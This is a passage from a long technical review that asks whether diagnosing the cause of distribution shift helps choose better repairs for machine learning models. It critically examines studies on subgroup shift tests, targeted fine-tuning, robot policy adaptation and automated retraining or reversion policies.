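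*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of models during the COVID-19 pandemic, found a similar contrast for retraining. The models produce lists of likely answers, and coverage is the share of cases in which the list includes the right one. On three badly affected tasks, retraining every quarter raised coverage by 18.9, 15.5 and 2.2 percentage points, but even the largest gain was not statistically significant after a correction for testing three tasks. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, and the strength of the alarm was a poor indicator of how far coverage had fallen.

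Liu and colleagues also compared two repairs that used the same number of labels. They added 250 labelled Puerto Rican cases to the training data, chosen either at random or from the group that the decision tree had found. Across five types of model, the cases from that group helped more, though the paper shows this only in a chart, without printing the figures. The comparison doesn't count the labelled Puerto Rican cases needed to find the group in the first place. An engineer who already had enough of those could have trained on all of them. Liu and colleagues call the whole case study a heuristic illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

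### First where, then how

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues developed a more careful way to find the affected group. They note that a model's average accuracy might fall only from 85% to 83% between two hospitals but much further for some patients, and that retraining the model for everyone could harm patients it still serves well.

Their method, SHIFT, has two stages of statistical tests. An engineer first chooses the smallest subgroup to consider, such as 5% of cases, and the largest acceptable rise in error, such as five percentage points. The first stage then tests, separately for input shift and Y|X shift, whether the error rose by more than that limit in any subgroup of at least that size. Suppose a model errs on 10% of patients over 80 in the source and 22% in the target. If the relation between inputs and outcomes had stayed the same, the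 new mix of patients over 80 would have raised the error only to 12%. Input shift therefore accounts for two points of the rise and Y|X shift for ten, so only the Y|X shift exceeds the five-point limit.

If the first stage finds such a subgroup, the second stage looks for a simpler explanation. For a Y|X shift, it considers a hypothetical target in which a case's risk depends only on its old risk and a few chosen variables:

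P(Y | X) = P_target(Y | chosen variables, old risk)

If this hypothetical target reproduces the rise in error to within five percentage points in every large subgroup, the chosen variables are a possible explanation. For instance, suppose that letting the risk vary with the number of medications gives an error of 20% for patients over 80, within five points of the actual error, and comes as close in every other large subgroup. The engineer should then look into medications. For an input shift, the method replaces the old distribution of the chosen variables with the new one and keeps the old distribution of the other variables given the chosen ones.

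SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a promising subgroup and the rest to test it, which helps avoid mistaking chance patterns for real changes. In a simulation where the relation had changed only for extreme values of one variable, SHIFT detected the change 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests. It needs outcomes from the target but not a causal graph.

In its second stage, SHIFT reports a set of variables as a possible explanation whenever the test fails to rule it out. With enough data, the method therefore misses the true set at most 5% of the time, provided that set is among the candidates. But with a small sample, the test can rule out few sets, so the method may report many variables that had nothing to do with the shift. Singh and colleagues expect a human expert to check the reported variables.

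### A targeted update for health insurance

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a neural network that predicts who has public health insurance. The network's accuracy was 13.7 percentage points lower in Louisiana than in Nebraska. The first stage found a subgroup, about half of the people in Louisiana, for whom accuracy fell by 19.4 points because of Y|X shift. The researchers had sorted the network's 34 inputs into five categories, and the second stage found that demographic variables could explain the subgroup's drop in accuracy.

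They then compared three repairs. The first retrained the model for everyone with all the variables. The second retrained it for everyone with the employment variables selected by TE-VIM, a rival diagnostic method. The third, the targeted repair, used only demographic variables and changed the model only for the subgroup that SHIFT had found. The table gives the AUROC on a scale up to 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

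| Model | Everyone | Subgroup harmed by the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) |
| Retrained with all variables | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) |
| Retrained with employment variables | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) |

The targeted update did best, but general retraining achieved about two thirds as much improvement without a diagnosis. For the subgroup the diagnosis identified, the two were almost equal. The intervals for the two repairs overlap in both columns. There could still be a real difference, since a direct comparison on the same people can be more precise than two separate intervals, but the paper reports no interval for the difference.

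Most of the targeted update's advantage must have come from people outside the subgroup, for whom it left the model unchanged. Singh and colleagues found a group for whom general retraining had made the model much worse, with an AUROC of 41.8 (interval 24.6 to 59.2), compared with 66.4 (46.8 to 83.6) for the targeted update. Both intervals are very wide. They picked this group because general retraining did badly there, which favours any other model in the comparison. The paper's table includes no group picked because the targeted update did badly.

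An engineer could also have limited the side effects without a diagnosis, by making a smaller change to the model or by keeping the old model wherever the new one did worse on test cases, but the experiment doesn't include such a repair. It also doesn't include a targeted update for a randomly chosen subgroup and category of variables, which would show how much of the gain came from choosing the right target and how much from changing less.

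The comparison with TE-VIM is also hard to interpret, because the two repairs use different variables and affect different people. Feng and colleagues had studied a similar model on the same two states, and their method ranked income highest. The three methods therefore gave three different diagnoses, and repairs based on each of them improved the model. That is encouraging for an engineer who wants a useful repair, but it means that a successful repair is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

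### A feature that meant two things

Singh and colleagues' second study gives stronger evidence for the value of diagnosis, though it estimates the size of the gain less precisely. A model trained at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmissions was 6.1 points less accurate at a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. In a subgroup of 41.8% of the patients there, input shift alone lowered accuracy by 15.4 points.

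SHIFT's leading explanation for both the input shift and the Y|X shift was the number of emergency department visits. Singh and colleagues note that when the same variable explains both shifts, its definition may have changed. For example, if a hospital records twice as many visits for the same patients, both the distribution of the variable and the risk at each value will change. When they checked how the data had been extracted, they found that the two hospitals had counted visits differently. After they corrected this, SHIFT no longer found a significant fall in accuracy from input shift in any large subgroup.

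This is one of the few published cases in which a statistical diagnosis led researchers to a data fault they hadn't planted. General retraining could have adapted to the new definition, but it wouldn't have revealed that the definitions differed. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because the paper doesn't give the accuracy after the correction, and a test can lose significance while a smaller drop in accuracy remains. The correction also may not have removed the Y|X shift.

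It is also unclear how quickly a simpler check would have found the fault. The model had only 27 inputs, so an analyst could have compared their averages across hospitals in an afternoon. But the hospitals serve different populations, so many of the averages may have differed for reasons unrelated to the fault.

### A diagnosis that rules a repair out

A diagnosis can also warn an engineer against a repair. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) studies models that treat groups of patients about equally in the source but not in the target. One model recognizes skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most about 1 percentage point among American patients, but by almost 13 points among patients in Colombia.

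Several methods can keep a model fair under a shift, but each works only if certain parts of the distribution stay the same. Schrouff and colleagues therefore tested which parts had changed:

1. Draw a simplified causal graph of the variables, such as age and sex, the skin condition and the photographs.
2. For each variable, reweight the source and target cases so that its direct causes have the same distribution in both.
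3. Test whether the variable still differs. If it does, the shift affects it directly and not only through its causes.

The Colombian patients were older. Age and sex did not fully explain the differences in how common three skin conditions were, and the photographs differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, older women with one common type of growth typically had five photographs each instead of three. Because all three parts had changed, none of the assumptions that guarantee fairness in the target held.

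Schrouff and colleagues tried a repair on a second model, which predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on general intensive care units and evaluated it on cardiac units. When they tested for shifts between the two, they found direct changes in the patients' age and sex, previous illnesses and treatments, so they expected that making the model fair in the general units wouldn't make it fair in the cardiac ones.

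They adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds, which requires patients with the same outcome to be equally likely to get a positive prediction whatever their age group. In the general units (the source), the violation of this rule fell almost to zero, and the gap in accuracy between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units (the target), the violation rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap grew from about 7 points to 11.4.

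The diagnosis was right to cast doubt on the repair, but it showed only that success was not guaranteed, not that the repair would fail. Testing the adjusted model on labelled cardiac patients would have revealed the harm directly, and this is how the researchers measured it. The diagnosis also didn't give them a good alternative. One method with a guarantee selects only inputs whose role stays the same, and in the intensive care example no usable inputs remained. Schrouff and colleagues instead suggest changes outside the model, such as collecting data early from likely new sites or predicting an outcome for which unfairness would matter less.

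### Repairing part of a network

Neural networks allow cleaner comparisons, because a researcher can apply the same repair to different parts of a network and see which works. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one part at a time on a small set of labelled target data and kept the rest fixed. The table gives the accuracy for two natural shifts, one to tissue images from a new hospital and the other to satellite images from other years and regions.

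| Part retrained | Tissue images | Satellite images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Whole network | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

The repairs that worked best for the hospital and for the satellite images each did little for the other. In other experiments, retraining the first part of the network worked best for blurred or noisy images, a middle part for new varieties of familiar objects, and the last layer when the relation between features and labels had changed.

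The best layer to retrain can depend on what shifted. Suppose a network predicts v·φ(Bx), where the first layer B transforms the input, φ is a fixed function and the last layer v combines the results. If a new camera turns every input x into Ax, and A is invertible, replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores the original predictions. Retraining only v may not, because the first layer may have discarded information needed for the prediction. If the inputs stay the same but every outcome becomes t times as large, replacing v with tv is enough. Retraining the whole network could reach either solution in principle, but with little target data it may also alter parts that were already correct.

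The right repair depended on the shift, but Lee and colleagues found it by trying every part of the network and testing the results on labelled target data. They also tested two automatic rules. The better one speeds up learning in layers where the training signal is large relative to the existing weights. On corrupted images, this rule reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for retraining the whole network and 82.8% for trying every part. On images whose labels the researchers had systematically swapped, the figures were 87.7%, 85.9% and 93.8%. A network has only a few such parts, so trying them all is often practical, and the benefit of choosing well shrank as the amount of target data grew.

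Diagnosis should be more valuable when there are no labels for testing repairs. Lee and colleagues also adapted networks to corrupted photographs using only the networks' own predictions. Adapting the whole network continuously reduced its accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adapting only the first block raised it to 49.0%. An engineer who knew that the images were corrupted could have chosen the first block in advance.

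Later results show that this kind of choice is easy to get wrong. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, used the training signal from misclassified images to pick three of a network's seven groups of layers for retraining, then tried all 35 possible combinations. The selected combination came 11th, no better than expected from a random choice, and Pasichnyk withdrew an earlier claim that the method works. The lowest-ranked layers were bad ones to retrain, so the ranking did help to avoid harm. The experiment corrected ordinary errors rather than the effects of a shift, but few studies of diagnosis compare their choice with every alternative.

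A repair can also change too little of the network to help. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studied networks that approximate physical simulations and applied them to new shapes. Adjusting only the final layer and the layers that standardise the features, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a new network from scratch. Retraining all the weights worked best.

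### Ten observations before training a robot

The most thorough comparison of repairs chosen using a diagnosis with repairs chosen without one comes from robotics. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They first retrained each part of five such networks separately and measured how far its weights moved. Changes in lighting and colour mainly affected the part that processes images, and reworded instructions mainly the part that processes language. New objects affected both the image part and the part that produces movements.

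The diagnosis estimates these needs before any retraining, using ten observations from the new setting that aren't labeled with the correct movements. For each part, it combines how much the part's internal activity differs from stored examples of normal activity with how sensitive the network's output is to that part's weights. The system then divides a fixed number of trainable weights among the parts in proportion to the estimates and trains them on 20 demonstrations per task.

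The table shows how often one network completed simulated tasks after the researchers changed the appearance, layout, objects and instructions all at once. Every method except the first and last had about 16 million trainable weights.

| Where the trainable weights went | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere (no retraining) | 23.4% |
| Random parts | 42.8% |
| Only the most affected part | 56.1% |
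| Evenly across the network | 62.4% |
| Adjusted during training | 67.3% |
| According to the diagnosis | 73.4% |
| Whole network retrained | 74.6% |

This experiment includes the controls that the insurance study lacks. All the methods learned from the same demonstrations, and the random allocation shows that an uneven repair helps only if the weights go to the right places. Allocating weights by the diagnosis also worked nearly as well as allocating them by the needs that the researchers had measured by retraining each part (73.8%). Several things had changed at once, and repairing only the most affected part did worse than spreading the weights evenly.

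The diagnosis mainly saved computation. Retraining the whole network was slightly more successful in these simulations, and an even allocation with twice as many weights reached 71.2%. An engineer with plenty of computing power would have gained little from the diagnosis here.

Syed and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, with 30 attempts per condition. After they reworded the instructions, the diagnosed repair succeeded 21 times, compared with 7 for an even allocation of about the same size and 22 for retraining the whole network. When objects partly hid the target, the diagnosed repair succeeded 16 times, and the method that adjusts its allocation during training succeeded 19 times with more than twice as many weights. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the diagnosis brought no advantage. It had indicated that the shift affected many layers to a similar degree, so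 there was little to gain from choosing among them. In the other conditions, the diagnosed repair usually did best among the methods that retrain only a few weights, but the margins were too small to be statistically significant in 30 attempts.

The diagnosis identifies which part of the network needs to change, so it can only guide retraining. A dirty camera lens and a dimmer room might both lead to retraining the part that processes images. Someone who knew the lens was dirty could wipe it and skip the 20 demonstrations.

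## Do automated systems choose better by diagnosing first?

Wiping a camera lens takes a person, but software can carry out many other repairs, such as retraining a model, restoring an older version of it or deleting impossible values. A few research systems detect a shift, choose a response and apply it without an engineer. These systems make it easier to test whether diagnosis helps, because a researcher can switch off the diagnostic step and rerun the system on the same data.

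### A language model that proposes reasons and repairs

Rauba and colleagues built a system called H-LLM to put their self-healing framework into practice. It uses GPT-4, a language model, and works as follows once a drift detector has raised an alarm:

1. The software summarizes the data from before and after the shift, including the smallest and largest values of each input.
2. GPT-4 suggests several reasons for the fall in performance, with confidence scores from 1 to 10.
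3. Using these reasons, GPT-4 proposes repairs, such as removing every record with an age above 188 and retraining.
4. The software tries the repairs on labelled cases that arrived between the shift and the alarm. It adopts the best one if it beats the current model.

The process takes 20 to 40 seconds. In the main experiment, the researchers simulated patients with eight measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and trained a model to predict diabetes. They then changed the relation between the measurements and the disease (a Y|X shift) and, at the same time, multiplied some of the new values by a constant (a data fault). The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

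| Corrupted values | No retraining | New model | H-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% in two columns | 44% | 70% | 93% |
| 5% in all eight columns | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| 20% in three columns | 46% | 61% | 70% |
| 50% in three columns | 49% | 51% | 52% |

In every case, the best repair was to remove corrupted data and retrain on the rest. The other methods retrained on the corrupted records because they couldn't delete any. Discarding every value outside the range of the original training data might have removed many of the same outliers without a diagnosis, but the experiment didn't test this. H-LLM also added its labelled test cases to the training data.

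H-LLM's lead was smaller against stronger methods that ignore the reason for a shift. In a wider comparison on the diabetes data, H-LLM was right 76% of the time, a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as labelled cases arrive) 70%, the adaptive random forest 69%, and a newly trained model 65%.

GPT-4's reasons weren't always sound. In one example, it gave data entry errors the maximum confidence of 10 because the lowest insulin value was negative. But the simulation draws insulin from a normal distribution with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 45, so about 3% of the uncorrupted values are negative too. If the example comes from this simulation, the lowest value would have been negative even without data entry errors.

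Rauba and colleagues tested the diagnoses by asking for the probability that each column was corrupted and checking the answers against the actual corruption. When only one column was corrupted, H-LLM gave it a higher probability the more obvious the corruption was. When all eight columns were corrupted, H-LLM gave them equal probabilities and got a perfect score, but a system with no information about the corruption would have given the same answer.

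### Undoing a fault on five datasets

A second experiment used five public datasets. The researchers multiplied randomly chosen inputs by a constant while the model was in use, and assumed that outcomes arrived late. H-LLM detected the corruption and converted the inputs back. In one version, it beat the best alternative by 2 percentage points for flight delays, 6 for electricity prices, 8 for weather, and 21 for both poker hands and forest cover.

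H-LLM's accuracy on each dataset was the same, to the nearest percentage point, in both versions of the experiment, which used different corruption settings. One would expect this if H-LLM completely undid the multiplication. The alternatives could only retrain, reuse old models or do nothing, and retraining was less useful because outcomes arrived late.

A reason-agnostic method could have undone this fault as well. Suppose the software standardises each input with its recent mean and standard deviation, much as Tent does with a network's internal features. If every value x becomes cx for some positive c, then

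(cx − cμ)/(cσ) = (x − μ)/σ

and the model receives the same numbers as before. This works for any column and any positive constant. It would do harm if the values had really changed, for example because a hospital's patients were now older, so a diagnosis could still be useful for deciding when to apply it. But every shift in this experiment was a fault.

The gain also depended on the type of model. On the weather data, H-LLM beat the best alternative by 2 to 7 points for the three models based on decision trees and by 11 to 30 points for the other seven. Most of those seven had been less accurate than the tree-based models before the repair.

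### What switching off the diagnosis removed

Rauba and colleagues also tested H-LLM on the diabetes data with parts of it disabled one at a time. The table adds the result for ordinary retraining from the wider comparison. Both tests seem to use the same set-up, since their figures for the full system and for no response match.

| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 76% |
| No testing of repairs | 62% |
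| No diagnosis | 52% |
| No response at all | 52% |
| Ordinary retraining | 65% |

Removing the diagnosis wiped out the whole gain, but this is weaker evidence that diagnosis matters than it looks. Without a diagnosis, GPT-4 proposed only actions that the researchers describe as nonsensical, so the tests had nothing good to select. If ordinary retraining had been on the list, a system with no diagnosis could probably have reached about 65%. It might have done better still if the list had also included a standard set of cleaning rules.

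The version that diagnosed the problem but didn't test its repairs did no better than ordinary retraining. The paper gives no margins of error for the versions with parts disabled, and standard deviations in the wider comparison were around 10 points, so the difference between 62% and 65% could be due to chance. The results still suggest that H-LLM needed its tests to beat retraining. False alarms also do H-LLM little harm because it keeps the current model unless a repair beats it in testing. A reason-agnostic system could use the same safeguard.

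### A controller that uses probabilities for the cheap decisions

Lamaakal and colleagues tested their drift-to-action controller on changes between real hospitals as well as artificial shifts. It weighs the actions against the probabilities of its four states, such as a covariate shift, with the score

score(a) = Σ b(d) G(d, a) − λ c(a)

where b(d) is the probability of state d, G(d, a) is the expected benefit of action a in that state, c(a) is the action's cost, and λ sets how much costs matter. Retraining costs 12 units, reverting 1.5, adapting the model without labels 1, recalibrating 0.2 and each label 0.05.

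Suppose λ = 1, and adapting is worth 4 units under a covariate shift but does 2 units of damage under a Y|X shift. Recalibrating is worth 1 unit in either case, so its score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the controller assigns a 70% probability to a covariate shift and 30% to a Y|X shift, adapting scores 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 1.2 and is the better choice. At 50% each, adapting scores zero, so the controller recalibrates instead.

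The controller uses these probabilities to guide its choice only while its upper limit on the error rate stays within a threshold, set at 20% in the experiments. Above that threshold, it hands cases to people and reverts to an older model, or retrains if it has reverted too recently, whatever the kind of shift. The full controller therefore makes its most expensive decisions without using the diagnosis.

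The table shows results for tissue images that arrive from one hospital after another. A violation is a time step at which the error rate exceeds 20%.

| Response | Cost | Violations | Lowest accuracy in any group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 71% |
| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 79% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 77% |
| Controller without the error check | 18.7 | 7 | 78% |
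| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 81% |

The full controller also had the fewest violations on two other streams, one of drawings and photographs and one of small images with artificial shifts. The version without the error check, which chose all its actions by the formula above, had slightly fewer violations than scheduled retraining on all three streams, at about half the cost. This is encouraging for the use of probabilities, but that version also had lower-cost actions available than the schedule did, which may explain the difference in cost.

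The violation counts make any system that can hand cases to people look better than it is. When the controller hands cases over, the researchers count errors only on the cases that the model still handles, and the main results don't show how many those were. The figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. On the tissue images, the paper reports that the full controller had no violations but took 62 time steps to bring the error rate back below the threshold. If the error rate never exceeded the threshold, the recovery time should have been zero.

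Every version in the main comparison uses the four probabilities. Lamaakal and colleagues could have tested a version that fixed each probability at 25% and kept the same actions, costs and error check. Comparing it with the original would have shown how much the diagnosis contributed.

### Acting on the size of the shift and its symptoms

A controller can also do without a diagnosis. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose a rule that makes no assumption about the mechanism behind a shift. Once a year, it measures how far the inputs have moved from those of recent years and how well the model is performing:

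- If the inputs have moved little, it does nothing.
- If they have moved moderately, it recalibrates, but only if the predicted probabilities no longer match the observed frequencies.
- If they have moved a lot, it retrains. It also recalibrates if the predicted probabilities or the ranking of cases have become poor.

Rahman and Tabassum tested the rule on 1.35 million loans, with a model that predicts default. They wanted performance to be steady as well as good, so they measured

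variation = average over years of (|change in AUROC| + |change in calibration error|)

where calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The table covers the nine years from 2010 to 2018. Each retraining costs 5 units and each recalibration costs 1.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Calibration error | Variation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
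| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Threshold rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The rule achieved about 60% of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. It triggered one retraining and two recalibrations, which should cost 7 units. The reported cost is 12, so it may include the initial training.

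The evidence that the rule makes performance steadier is weak. The 95% interval for its variation (0.026 to 0.069) almost entirely overlaps the interval for yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066). Rahman and Tabassum also seem to have chosen the rule's thresholds using the same nine years on which they evaluated it. They tried 23 distinct versions and picked the one with the least variation within a cost limit. A version with one fewer recalibration had a variation of 0.035, which is worse than never updating. They also didn't compare the rule with retraining once on a fixed date, which could have shown whether the rule's timing mattered.

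Because the rule checks the inputs first, it can miss a pure Y|X shift. If a recession makes the same kinds of borrower default more often, the inputs may hardly change, and then the rule won't retrain the model, however inaccurate it becomes. If a data fault changes the inputs a lot, the rule will retrain the model on the faulty records. The experiment doesn't test either case separately, so it shows that occasional updates can be worthwhile, but not whether a diagnosis would have improved them.

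### Retrain, alert or revert

Sadeghian and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of complete policies. They score each one by its net utility:

U = number of correct predictions − C_r N_r − C_a N_a − C_b N_b

N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and reversions, and the C terms are the penalties for each one, measured in correct predictions. The penalty for an alert is 5% of the penalty for a retraining, and the penalty for a reversion is 20% of it. If the penalty for a retraining is 100, a policy with 70,000 correct predictions, 5 retrainings, 20 alerts and 2 reversions scores 70,000 − 500 − 100 − 40 = 69,360.

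Their own cautious policy alerts a person if there are signs of a shift but its three conditions for retraining (a detected shift, enough labels and a large enough fall in accuracy) don't all hold. In the two trials, a new model first handles 20% of the cases and then all of them, and the policy reverts to the old model if the new one does badly or the inputs look corrupted. The researchers compared this cautious policy with six others:

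- never retrain
- retrain after every 2,700 cases
- retrain at every signal from the detector and use the new model at once
- retrain at every signal but put the new model through the two trials first
- send alerts but never change the model
- retrain at a signal only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost

The last policy estimates the benefit of retraining by multiplying the fall in accuracy by the number of cases expected before the next signal. If accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points and the next signal is expected after 4,000 cases, the benefit is 200 correct predictions. The policy then retrains if retraining costs no more than those predictions are worth.

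Eight of the 13 data streams were real, covering electricity prices, flight delays, weather, forest cover, poker hands and insects recorded by sensors. The researchers made the other five by adding changes or faults to real streams. They expected the cautious policy to beat all the simpler policies in most comparisons, but it didn't. When the penalty for each retraining was one correct prediction, the cautious policy ranked worse on average (3.65) than scheduled retraining (1.77) and retraining at every signal (2.15), among the six policies that ignore the penalty. The differences in rank between the cautious policy and the others were not statistically significant.

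The cautious policy did make fewer unnecessary changes. On the poker stream, which has no known shift, it never retrained, while the scheduled policy retrained 379 times for no gain in accuracy. On a stream with one added abrupt change, it retrained a total of 60 times before the change across 30 runs, compared with 510 times for the policy that retrained at every signal. Whether avoiding these retrainings is worthwhile depends on the resources retraining requires.

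### Where caution paid

On four streams, the cautious policy beat both simple retraining policies and never retraining within these ranges of retraining costs:

| Stream | Range of costs |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity, with a temporary fault and then a real change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with an added gradual change | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, with an added abrupt change | 237 to 961 |

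On the first stream, the cautious policy scored 387 less than scheduled retraining when the penalty for each retraining was 1. But its retrainings, alerts and reversions together incurred the same penalty as about 9.75 fewer retrainings than the schedule made, so the gap shrank by about 9.75 each time the penalty per retraining rose by 1. The two policies drew level after a rise of 387/9.75, or about 40, which put the penalty at 41, the lower end of the range.

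The four streams come from only two datasets, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. The result for the first stream also depended on the model. The main experiments used a Hoeffding tree, but with a naive Bayes classifier, retraining at every signal beat the cautious policy.

The policy that compares benefits with costs was a stronger rival to the cautious policy, which ignores the cost of retraining when it decides what to do. When a retraining cost 100, the cost-benefit policy did better on eight streams and worse on five. At a cost of 1,000, it did better on seven and worse on five, with one too close to call. It achieved this even though its estimates were crude and, on some streams, it almost stopped retraining when the cost was high.

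### Why it lost on the corrupted stream

The researchers designed one stream to show the value of reverting. They took flight data and, from a certain point on, changed the units of some values and deleted others. The faults were subtle enough to escape the policy's check on the quality of the inputs, which flagged only 0.5% of them. The researchers expected the policy to retrain on the bad data, find in the trials that the new model was worse, and revert, while policies without trials would have to keep the bad model.

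In 22 of the 30 runs, the cautious policy reverted after the corruption began because a new model had done badly. But at a retraining cost of 1, its net utility was 301,518, compared with 327,337 for retraining at every signal and 324,879 for scheduled retraining. It beat only the two policies that never retrain.

The corruption doesn't seem to be the main reason the cautious policy lost. On the same flight data without added faults, it trailed retraining at every signal by 28,735, slightly more than the 25,819 on the corrupted stream. Sadeghian and colleagues again blame small training sets and the decision tree, which handled the 6,585 different flight numbers poorly. With naive Bayes instead of the tree, the policy trailed by 16,318 on the corrupted stream.

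The trials also seem to have rejected useful models. Removing them, which also removed the ability to revert, raised net utility on 11 of the 13 streams at a retraining cost of 1. On the uncorrupted flight data, net utility rose by 17,937. To pass the second trial, a new model must do clearly better than the old one on the cases where exactly one of them is right. If there are 100 such cases, the new model must be right on at least 55. A better model that is right on 55% of such cases in the long run would pass only about half the time.

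The design also assumes that a model shouldn't adapt to corrupted data, which makes sense if someone will soon repair the feed. Nobody repairs it in this stream, so a model that has learned from corrupted records may suit later cases better.

### How much of this is diagnosis?

The policy's triggers only partly diagnose the shift. A detector signal and a fall in accuracy are symptoms, and the number of available labels is a practical constraint, so none of them shows why performance fell. The quality check comes closer to a diagnosis because it flags inputs that are missing, stuck at one value or more than three standard deviations from their usual mean or variance. But a real change in the world can also move an input that far, so the check can't reliably tell faults from real changes.

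Sadeghian and colleagues ran two tests that bear on the value of this partial diagnosis. In one, they turned off the part of the quality check that keeps suspect cases away from the drift detector. Average net utility didn't clearly change on a group of four streams, but it rose by 13,030 on one insect stream, perhaps because the check had been delaying detection of real changes.

The other test was about how long the policy should wait before retraining again after it has reverted. If the inputs looked corrupted, the policy waits until 200 cases in a row look clean, or for 5,000 cases at most. If the new model simply did badly, it waits for 1,500 cases, or fewer in an emergency. A simpler version waits for 5,000 cases whatever the reason.

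On the stream designed for this test, the two versions scored almost the same. The simpler version was still waiting after an earlier reversion when the corruption began, so it had no new model on trial and avoided the problem the test was meant to create. The researchers then built another stream, with 2,266 corrupted cases followed by 500 clean ones and then a real change. In all 30 runs, the original version was ready to retrain with 146 cases to go before the change, while the simpler version was still waiting. The original was right 67.0% of the time and the simpler version 62.5%.

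In this rare case, an automated system did better because its response depended on the apparent cause. But the researchers chose the timing of the shift to produce this effect, and they note that the effect would have disappeared if the shift had come 200 cases earlier. The two versions also differ in how long they wait after a model does badly, so shortening the wait regardless of the cause might have worked just as well.

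### The comparison that is missing

None of these four papers compares systems with and without a diagnosis while keeping the actions and tests the same. When Rauba and colleagues removed the diagnosis, their system also lost the sensible repairs. Lamaakal and colleagues kept the probabilities in both versions of their controller. Rahman and Tabassum's rule has no diagnosis to remove, and Sadeghian and colleagues varied only parts of a partial diagnosis. The robot experiment by Syed and colleagues came closer to such a comparison, because all the methods learned from the same demonstrations, but the diagnosis only determined which parts of a network to retrain.

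A fair comparison would give every version of the system the same labelled cases, the same number of repairs it could test, and the same fixed list of repairs to choose from, such as retraining, recalibrating, removing outliers, rescaling a column, reverting, or waiting. One version would use its diagnosis to decide which repairs to test, and another would choose them at random or in a fixed order. A third could receive the diagnosis from a different shift, to check whether the content of the diagnosis matters. A fourth could receive the true cause, to show how much a perfect diagnosis would add.

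The value of a diagnosis should depend heavily on how many repairs the system can test. Suppose that one of 20 possible repairs works and the system has time to test five. Five repairs chosen at random will include the right one 25% of the time, so a diagnosis that ranks it in the top five 80% of the time helps a lot. If the system can test all 20 accurately, it will find the right repair anyway, and the diagnosis only saves time.

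When labels are scarce, a diagnosis could help even if the system can test every repair, because a bad repair may score highest by luck. When a model's true accuracy is 70%, a test on 200 cases has a standard error of about three percentage points. If 19 repairs all gave that true accuracy and their test errors were independent, the highest score would average about 76%. Testing all the repairs on the same cases usually reduces this problem, but using a diagnosis to test fewer repairs would reduce it further.

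The shifts should include pairs that look alike in the inputs but need different repairs, such as a failed join and a real fall in listening. H-LLM's experiments included only shifts caused by corrupted values, so a system that always cleaned the data would not have been penalized for it. In the proposed comparison, that system would sometimes delete or rescale correct values, and the researchers could measure how often a diagnosis prevents this.
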